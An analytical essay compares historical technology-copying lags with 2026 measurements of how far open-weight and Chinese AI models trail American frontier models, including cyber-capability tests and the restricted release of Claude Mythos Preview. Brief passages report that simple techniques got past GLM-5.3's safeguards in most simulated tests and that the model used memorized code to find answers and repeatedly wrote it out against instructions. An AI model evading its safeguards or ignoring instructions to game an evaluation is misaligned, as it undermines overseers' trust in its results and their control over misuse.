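Problems with supply, production and incentives held back Soviet computing more than its engineers did. Western export controls made it difficult to buy chipmaking equipment, and Soviet factories struggled to make reliable chips in large numbers. Managers had little reason to risk their production targets on new machines, and users often had to maintain their own computers and write their own software. American manufacturers had many commercial customers who paid for the next generation of computers and found uses for them. The political scientist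 Joseph Nye estimates that at the end of the 1980s the Soviet Union had 50,000 personal computers and the United States had 30 million. Other estimates for the Soviet Union are several times higher, but still a small fraction of the American figure.

### Ding's argument that spread matters more than invention

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that countries gain economic power mainly by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, through many industries. Inventing them first, or dominating the industry that makes them, matters less. Spreading them takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local uses.

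In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and had outstanding chemists. But the United States became the leading economic power, which Ding thinks happened largely because machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through American manufacturing. In the 1980s, Japan overtook the United States in memory chips and dominated consumer electronics, and many people expected it to become the leading economy. But computers spread more widely through American industry, and Japan's economy never overtook America's.

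Three historical rivalries are a small sample, and the countries differed in more than their engineers. The United States, for example, had more land, people and natural resources than Germany. But Ding identifies an advantage that can outlast a monopoly, since a rival may build the same machine within a year but need another twenty to use it as widely.

But Ding is explaining national productivity, and some strategic capabilities are useful even if they don't spread at all. Yardley's small bureau gave Hughes the Japanese telegrams without the United States needing to train thousands of codebreakers first.

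### What the follower has to copy

The short copying lags in industry and the long ones for weapons mostly measure the copying of different things. An idea can spread as soon as somebody publishes or leaks it, as Ufimtsev's equations did. A design takes longer, but a rival can buy a product and take it apart, or steal the drawings. Firms that make similar products can often then produce their own version in a year or two, because they already have the factories, suppliers and trained staff.

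Tacit skill, the know-how that people can't fully write down, is harder to get. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) explains that engineers often can't find the specialised knowledge they need in publications, so they must develop it themselves or ask other specialists, who often work for competitors. American engineers could telephone colleagues at rival firms, but Soviet engineers copying IBM computers usually didn't have that option.

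An industrial base takes longest to copy because it consists of many firms with specialized skills. A country without one may have to learn to make special alloys, engines, sensors and software before it can build a good aircraft.

Copying well takes skill. In *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, Mansfield found that Japanese firms tended to develop products faster and more cheaply than American ones, but apparently only when they built on technology from outside the firm. Two followers with the same stolen design may therefore take very different amounts of time to catch up.

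### Which cases are missing

All of these samples are biased. Mansfield's firms chose to introduce their products, so his sample leaves out inventions they kept off the market or used only in secret. The country studies focus on major technologies that eventually spread widely, which makes universal adoption look more certain than it is. Any average that counts only completed lags leaves out monopolies that nobody has yet broken, so it will tend to be too short.

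The military literature is probably biased the other way, toward technologies that spread slowly. Scholars write about stealth aircraft and carriers because so few countries have them, and they rarely write books about something like an improved radio that every army copied within two years. Neither a one-to-three-year industrial lag nor a thirty-year stealth lag is a fair average for strategic technology as a whole.

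### What predicts a short or a long lag

Some features of a technology and its followers nevertheless recur across the studies and the historical cases.

| Shorter lag | Longer lag | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The follower starts before the leader succeeds | The follower waits for a finished product | Zenit; Soviet copies of IBM computers |
| The follower already makes something similar | It must build a new industry | German battleships; Chinese stealth aircraft |
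| Published work or the product itself reveals the method | The method depends on unwritten skill | Ufimtsev's equations; jet engines |
| The technology works with few changes | Users must reorganise to benefit | Nuclear bombs; aircraft carriers |
| Many customers pay for development | Only a government pays | Personal computers; stealth aircraft |
| The follower urgently wants it | It has other priorities | The Soviet bomb; the British bomb |

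How quickly a follower copies a technology probably depends most on its existing industry and when it starts. Commercial demand can help the leader as well as the followers, since American customers paid for the computers that left Soviet ones further behind. A follower cannot always make up for a long delay on one essential part by being quick at the others, because the system won't work until it has them all. The Soviet Union had the theory of stealth nineteen years before the F-117 flew, but did not build a stealth aircraft in the three decades before it collapsed.

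## How far behind the leading AI models are the followers?

In 2026 the best AI models that anyone could download were about four to eight months behind the best models on sale. That lag is shorter than most of the Cold War lags and much shorter than the one to three years firms usually need to duplicate a competitor's major product.

Roughly the same figure applies to both a rival state and the general public, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai develop most of the leading open-weight models. Anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on a home computer. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

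The leading American developers are much closer to one another. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that scored within one point of each other on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Google reached the same level two weeks later, and Meta did on 8 April.

### The measurements

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, published a widely discussed estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May (CAISI, 2026) and *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. The AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work for the British government. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

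Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) made their own comparison for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* The Decoder reported an estimate by Lyptus Research of the gap in cyber capabilities, and Mint reported an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that gives the gap as a percentage. An independent analysis of 17 benchmarks separated public tests from private ones.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Method | Result |
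|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models against the best of any kind, 2023–25 | Index of many benchmarks | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight against closed models, January–May 2026 | Same index, measured daily | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models | Item response model, 16 benchmarks | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 against American models | Item response model, 15 benchmarks | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
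| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight against closed models, cyber only | 70 short tasks and some simulated networks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Open-weight against closed models | When each group first reached a given score | 8 to 10 months on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones |
| Lyptus Research | 2026 | Open-weight against closed models, cyber only | Length of task a model can complete | 5.7 months |
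| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Open-weight models against the closed models of late 2025 | Average of four benchmarks | 4.8 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 against closed models, cyber only | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Autumn 2026 | Best Chinese against best American model | Scores on one benchmark, LiveBench | 3% |

The table's figures for GLM-5.2 are the times between its release and the releases of the American models that CAISI said performed about as well. CAISI itself did not state a lag in months.

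### From test scores to months

A single round of tests measures only the capability gap. To work out the lag, researchers also need to know when the leader reached the follower's current score.

Epoch measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The time since that date was the day's lag. The lag averaged four months.

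The estimated lag depends heavily on what "significantly" means. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the resamples, a lenient test that favors followers. When Epoch required the follower to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

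The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that followers are falling behind. The earlier figure is an average over almost three years, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag also varied a lot within that period, and in 2024 the open-weight Llama 3.1-405B briefly matched the best closed model.

CAISI and Epoch also measure the gap from different starting points. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Epoch would count from when a model better than GPT-5 appeared. On its index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed GPT-5 by November 2025, so by Epoch's stricter rule a model equal to GPT-5 could be only about five months behind in April. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from how they count. CAISI's count more directly measures how long it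 took a follower to match GPT-5's ability.

The result also depends on when the lag is measured. A follower's lag falls when it releases a new model, then grows until its next release unless the leader stops improving. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models on a broad index, judged it comparable to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both then less than three months old. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasts this with earlier estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. But The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third on the index in July to ninth by mid-September, as American companies released newer models.

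Others doubted that Kimi K3 had caught up even in July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 disputed the face-value reading of its launch benchmarks, which put it level with American models released 7 to 49 days earlier. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put it at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

### CAISI's item response model

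CAISI uses a method from exam design. If some students sit easy exams and others sit hard ones, their raw marks aren't comparable. An *item response model* estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

Each AI model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

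p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

If ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds:

leader's odds / follower's odds = e^(θ_leader − θ_follower).

CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of success. In its May report, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are

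3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 12.5 to 1, so it solves the task 12.5 / 13.5 ≈ 93% of the time.

| V4 Pro's success rate on a task | GPT-5.5's success rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the odds ratio could plausibly be from about 10 to 16. CAISI's July report describes the scale slightly differently, with 400 points multiplying the odds by ten. That would make the ratio about 14 and barely change the 93% figure.

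CAISI estimates the gap in months by plotting each model's ability score against its release date and fitting a straight line through the best models from each country. In May, the American line was roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

The model's main simplification is that it gives each AI system a single level of ability across all kinds of task. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems on one maths test, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, it scored 46%, compared with GPT-5.5's 79%. An overall lag of eight months can therefore combine a very short lag in mathematics with a much longer one in abstract reasoning.

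### Public tests flatter the followers

Developers can prepare a model for a test whose questions are public, either deliberately or by accident, when the questions end up in its training data. They can't easily do this for a held-out test, whose questions the testers keep private.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On the benchmarks CAISI chose before it saw the results, V4 Pro was level with the much older GPT-5. The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 was especially large on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

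Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

An analysis of 17 benchmarks recorded when a closed model first reached each of a series of scores and when an open-weight model first matched it. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The recent lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

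Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to protect their questions often run open-weight models through an outside hosting company rather than the developer's own service, and technical faults at the host can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running the Chinese models on servers it controlled. The longer lag on private tests is probably mostly real, since Epoch AI also warns that its own estimate of the lag may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

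A model can lead on one public test and trail far behind on another. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 came first in a web design ranking based on people's preferences, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths problems, while some American models solved close to 90%.

### Followers do worse on long tasks

AISI's estimate runs from four months to seven because AISI used two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular cyber skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as models released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One of these, called "The Last Ones", requires an attacker to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.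 DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, and on the network it did worse than a seven-month-old, second-rank model.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stops because it lacks the cyber skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the same network but was well behind the leaders. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best models did so in six and seven. The agencies also asked the models to write programs that exploit known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best models achieved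 full control on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. The agencies did not convert these results into a lag in months, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 has an unusually wide margin of error because it is based only on the browser test.

Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 show a similar split between finding flaws and exploiting them. According to KrASIA, the company reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% for finding and confirming flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. For building working exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai has little reason to understate its own model's performance, so the exploit comparison is fairly convincing.

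Epoch estimates that GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months on cyber tasks, which is towards the long end of AISI's range. Epoch's findings page also gives a lag of about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

### What a 3% gap means

Bloomberg Intelligence reported that Chinese models trailed American ones by 3% on benchmark scores, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in 2026. The 3% gap is between DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on LiveBench, and an Anthropic model that scored 83.4.

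A percentage like this depends heavily on the test. On the maths test where V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved all of them, the gap was also 3%, but on ARC-AGI-2 the gap between the same two models was 42%. CAISI put V4 Pro, the Chinese model, eight months behind. A test that is nearly too easy for both models can't measure how much better the leader is.

Another index gave a very different result later in the autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47, or 28% lower, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which accounts for part of the gap.

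A gap on an index is easier to interpret if we know how fast the leader is improving. Epoch found that open-weight models were 8 points behind on average in early 2026. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

This lag is longer than Epoch's headline figure of four months but close to the six months Epoch found under its stricter rule, which also makes no allowance for error in the scores.

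### Is the lag shrinking?

The evidence on whether the lag is shrinking is mixed. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent AI progress into periods that each began with a new kind of model, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed one. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first closed model that reasons step by step before answering. For agents, which can carry out long tasks with software tools, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time roughly halves with each period. AISI also found a shorter lag on cyber tasks than in 2025.

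However, the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Three periods are also very few to establish a trend from. The time taken to match the first model of a period can fall without followers getting any closer to the current frontier, because the leaders keep releasing better models.

There is better evidence that some lag has persisted. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, more than five months after Claude Opus 4 came out, but CAISI (2025) found it worse than Opus 4 on long software and cyber tasks. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, points out that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models months behind, while commentators kept describing China as catching up.

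A shorter lag would not necessarily mean a smaller capability gap. thezvi writes that Kimi K3 is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models were, "but the months are denser now". At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, a four-month lag equals nearly 5 points. At 6 points a year, the rate Epoch gives for models that don't reason step by step, it would equal 2.

### The case against CAISI's figure

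The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which sets the rules on exporting AI chips to China, so a large and growing American lead would make the department's policy look successful. The article also notes that CAISI's graph shows a widening gap, whereas the Artificial Analysis index at the time showed a roughly constant one.

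Critics can also object to CAISI's choice of tests. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally but gave V4 Pro only one abstract reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2. That test therefore counted as much as three maths tests together, and V4 Pro did badly on it. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 two months later, it left out ARC-AGI-2 and added a second current cyber test. GLM-5.2 may well be a better model than V4 Pro, but the change of tests could also partly explain why the estimated lag fell from eight months to six. Outsiders also can't check the results on CAISI's private tests.

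These objections weaken the claim that the gap is widening more than they weaken the estimate of eight months. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own result on a public science test. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found a similar lag on private tests. CAISI's cyber tests and AISI's short cyber tasks both put GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6. An agency trying to exaggerate the American lead would be unlikely to publish a lag of only four months.

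### Models that developers have not released

All the lags in months run from one model's release to another's, but developers have working models before they release them. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable 5. If the leader waits d₁ months before release and the follower waits d₂, then the lag between their finished models is

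L + d₁ − d₂,

where L is the lag between the releases. Suppose the measured lag is six months, the leader waits four months and the follower waits one. The follower is then nine months behind.

Epoch warns that its estimate of the gap may be too low because leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. Every figure in the table has this bias, including Bloomberg's percentage, because an unreleased model can't raise the leader's public score. Followers can also withhold models, which would bias the figures the other way. But open-weight developers compete by publishing, and American companies probably spend longer on safety testing, so the table more likely understates the true lead than overstates it.

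## How long have particular AI breakthroughs stayed exclusive?

None of four well-known AI breakthroughs since 2020 stayed exclusive for much more than a year after its developer announced it. The most recent was the hacking skill of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had a comparable model about three weeks later.

| Breakthrough | First shown | Nearest rival | Rival state (China) | Everyone |
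|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, predicting protein shapes | November 2020 | 7½ months | 7½ months | 7½ months |
| GPT-4, general ability | March 2023 | About a year | 16 months | 16 months |
| o1, step-by-step reasoning | September 2024 | 2 to 4 months | 2 to 4 months | 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, cyber skill | April 2026 | About 3 weeks | 3 to 5 months | 3 to 5 months |

### AlphaFold 2, GPT-4 and o1

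In November 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, often about as accurately as a laboratory experiment. DeepMind published few details of the method at first, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small team of academics came fairly close to reproducing the system within seven months. On 15 July 2021 researchers led from the University of Washington published their version, RoseTTAFold, and DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code the same day. RoseTTAFold was less accurate, so DeepMind ended its own monopoly when it released the code to every follower at once.

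OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Google had no clear equal on sale until February 2024, and Anthropic had none until March 2024. Counting from the end of GPT-4's training, OpenAI was ahead for about nineteen months. In July 2024, Meta published Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model at least as good as the original GPT-4. Anyone in China could download it, so China then had access to a GPT-4-level model, whether or not a Chinese company could build one. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had built one by December 2024 at the latest.

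OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, worked through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek offered a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later, and on 20 January 2025 it published the finished model, R1, for anyone to download. In this case, OpenAI's nearest competitor was based in China, the main US rival in AI. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computation used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

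The lags in the table get shorter after GPT-4, but the table has only three cases. Reasoning and hacking are also much narrower skills than general ability, so they may be easier to match.

### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the closest thing so far to an exclusive, strategic AI capability. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general sale because it was unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and set aside up to $100 million of free use. It later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.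 Britain's AISI also had access for testing.

Strictly speaking, Anthropic's monopoly ended once these partners could use the model. Anthropic may have had the model to itself for about seven weeks before that, if Cloutier and colleagues are right that training finished in mid-February. The partners also included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop their own AI models, so the restriction excluded the general public and foreign governments more thoroughly than it excluded Anthropic's competitors. However, being able to use a model does not show a competitor how to build one.

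On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quoted Anthropic's warning that such capabilities would soon spread. Anthropic restricted access to give defenders a head start. By its own account, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fixed flaws stay fixed, so the partners could keep some of the benefit after others caught up, whereas a codebreaker gets nothing new once the other side changes its cipher.

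### Three weeks until GPT-5.5

The best public evidence on how long the lead lasted comes from "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

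On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the same network in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. AISI tested both models again in May, using a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | AISI's report | Attempts that finished the network |
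|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 was therefore about level with the Mythos Preview of April. It is less clear whether it was level with the newer version. With so few attempts, two equally good models would split nine successes six to three, or more unevenly, over a third of the time. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that the newer version finished a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before, so Anthropic had probably moved ahead again without announcing a new model.

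On shorter tests of single skills, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were close from the start. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's averages for expert-level tasks as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. AISI's first report had put Mythos Preview at 73%, more than four points above that average, so a gap of about three points between the models is very weak evidence of which was better.

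All these results come from controlled tests that were easier than a real attack. The simulated networks had no staff defending them, and the tests did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests are therefore better evidence of how the two models compare than of how dangerous either one is.

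Three weeks is far too short to train and test a frontier model, so OpenAI must already have been well into developing GPT-5.5 when Anthropic made its announcement, just as Soviet engineers were already building Zenit when Corona returned its first film. Anthropic's restricted release limited who could use Mythos Preview, but it did not stop OpenAI from building an equal model, and complete secrecy would not have done so either.

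AISI and CAISI usually switch off American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the versions on public sale keep them on. The public could therefore buy GPT-5.5, the nearest rival to Mythos, within weeks of the Mythos announcement, but could not freely use all the capabilities AISI had measured.

American companies kept competing on restricted models. Anthropic's successor model, Mythos 5, is Claude Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Aisle, a security firm, claimed that its own system was already beating Mythos in several tests. Axios also said that researchers could find many of the same bugs without such models. If so, the restriction held back defenders and attackers outside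 Project Glasswing less than one might expect.

### When Chinese models caught up

In June the Chinese security firm 360 claimed that its Tulongfeng system matched Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, but no independent party had confirmed this. If the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured in July held, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November. But AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

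Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, exactly 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI wrote that such successes were "no longer exclusive to a small set of models", since four publicly available closed models had also completed it.

Despite its one success in ten attempts, Kimi K3 did not match Mythos Preview. It averaged 17 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, which was over five months old by then. Kimi K3 also built no complete exploits on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome. As with the Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1953, the length of the lead depends on whether we measure it to a rival's first success of any kind or to the point where a rival performs equally well.

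GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, has a stronger claim. The company announced it on 14 August and released it for download later that month. By the company's own figures, the model is about level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai also ran a timed test, which showed a large gap.

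| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Exploit tasks completed in two hours | 105 | Mythos 5: 181 |
| Z.ai | Exploit tasks completed in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Anthropic | Complete exploits in 410 attempts | 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Irregular, a security research firm | Multi-stage attack scenarios completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set |

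Anthropic's test, which used ExploitBench, bears most directly on Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports 50 and 56 successes. A difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be chance. Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 on a private set of 100 exploit tasks, and it fully succeeded on 4%. Neither its predecessor, GLM-5.2, nor Opus 4.6, the best American model in February, had succeeded on any.

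These success rates of 12% and 14% don't seem comparable with the 54.4% that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark. Anthropic's figures include only complete exploits, while Z.ai seems to have reported ExploitBench's overall score, which gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% on that measure without building one complete exploit.

So less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 probably matched it at building exploits. Anthropic said much the same on 29 September, when Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Anthropic is not neutral, since it competes with Z.ai and argues that releasing such a model without strong safeguards is dangerous. But CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks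 in controlled tests, researchers say*. Four months before late August was late April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were the leading models.

It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos Preview at everything else. GLM-5.3 completed fewer than a quarter of Irregular's scenarios, which required a model to plan, coordinate several steps and recover from failures. That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. No independent test has shown that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos 5, and Z.ai's own exploit results suggest it is well behind.

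Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill at finding flaws may also come from memorization. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and tested whether the model could find them, which is easier if it has memorized the original code and can compare the two versions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some of those runs, the memorized code only confirmed a flaw the model had already found. In a separate test, Irregular instructed the model not to write out memorized code, but it repeatedly did so.

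This is a good reason to doubt any model's score for finding flaws in well-known software, including Z.ai's 84.5%. But Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so this is weaker evidence that GLM-5.3 is worse than its American rivals.

Z.ai had planned to restrict GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. It had also trained the model to refuse malicious requests and added systems to screen requests. But when people run a model on their own machines, its developer cannot monitor how they use it, and they can retrain it to stop refusing. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. Z.ai's release effectively gave the capability to everyone with enough computing power to run the model.

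### Matching an old model and holding the lead

By the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Anthropic had been supplying Mythos 5 for months. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek published R1. In both cases, the follower ended the leader's monopoly on an older level of ability, but the leader already had a better model.

Kimi K3 lost ground in the same way. In July 2026 it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but within two months it had fallen to ninth. The Korea Times attributes the fall to new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Anyone who had downloaded Kimi K3 in July could still do as much with it in September, but an opponent with one of the newer models now had a larger advantage.

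American companies lose first place quickly too. On Epoch AI's capability index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-5 about three months after GPT-5 came out. By February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level. To stay first, a company therefore has to release a better model every few months.

A government can keep a lead for longer than any of its companies can. When Google overtook OpenAI, the best model was still American, and the US government could switch suppliers. It would lose its lead over China only when Chinese models passed the best American one. But it would have to keep access to several companies, because the one with the best model might lose its lead within months.

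## How do followers in AI catch up?

AI developers catch up with a leader by using published research, hiring its staff and training on its models' outputs. They could also steal a finished model, which could remove almost the whole lag. The other methods save a follower some research and experiments, but it still has to train its own model, which can take months.

| Channel | What the follower gets | What it still needs | Time it might save |
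|---|---|---|---|
| Published research, or proof that something works | An idea and a reason to pursue it | Experiments and a training run | Months or more |
| Hired staff | Know-how, including what failed | Computing power and a training run | Months, but nobody has measured it well |
| Distillation | Examples of the leader's model at work | A good model to train on them | From very little to about a year |
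| Stolen weights | The finished model | Enough chips to run it | Nearly the whole lag |

The times are rough judgements, because followers usually use several of these channels at once.

### Published research and proof that something works

The most important idea behind today's language models has been public since 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design that nearly all of these models use.

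Developers now publish less, but rivals still learn from a new product that something is possible, as Stalin learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work. OpenAI revealed little about how it had trained o1, yet other companies had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement. If that is true, Anthropic understood the method months before it released a reasoning model in February 2025, five months after o1-preview.

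In Epoch's analysis, Anson Ho doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a large shortage of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Those two companies spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not need to do if the leaders' ideas reached them ready to use. Even a follower that completely understood a new model on the day of its release might need another three months for a training run.

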